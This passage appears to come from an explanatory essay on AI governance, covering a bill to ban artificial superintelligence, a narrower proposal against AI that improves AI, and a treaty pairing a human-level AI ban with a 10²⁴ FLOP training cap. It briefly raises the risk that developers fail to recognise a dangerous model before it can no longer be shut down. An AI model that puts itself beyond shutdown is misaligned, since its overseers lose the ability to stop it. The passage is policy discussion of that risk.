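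The bill partly deals with this by requiring companies to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The new department could stop a run whose plans looked dangerous, but it would have the same trouble predicting the result as the company. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI.

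Governments could also use both kinds of rule, as the 2023 treaty does. It bans human-level AI and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would know before a run whether it was too large, and if a smaller run produced something dangerous, the ban on human-level AI would still require them to shut it down. That ban helps only if developers recognise what they have made while they can still turn it off.
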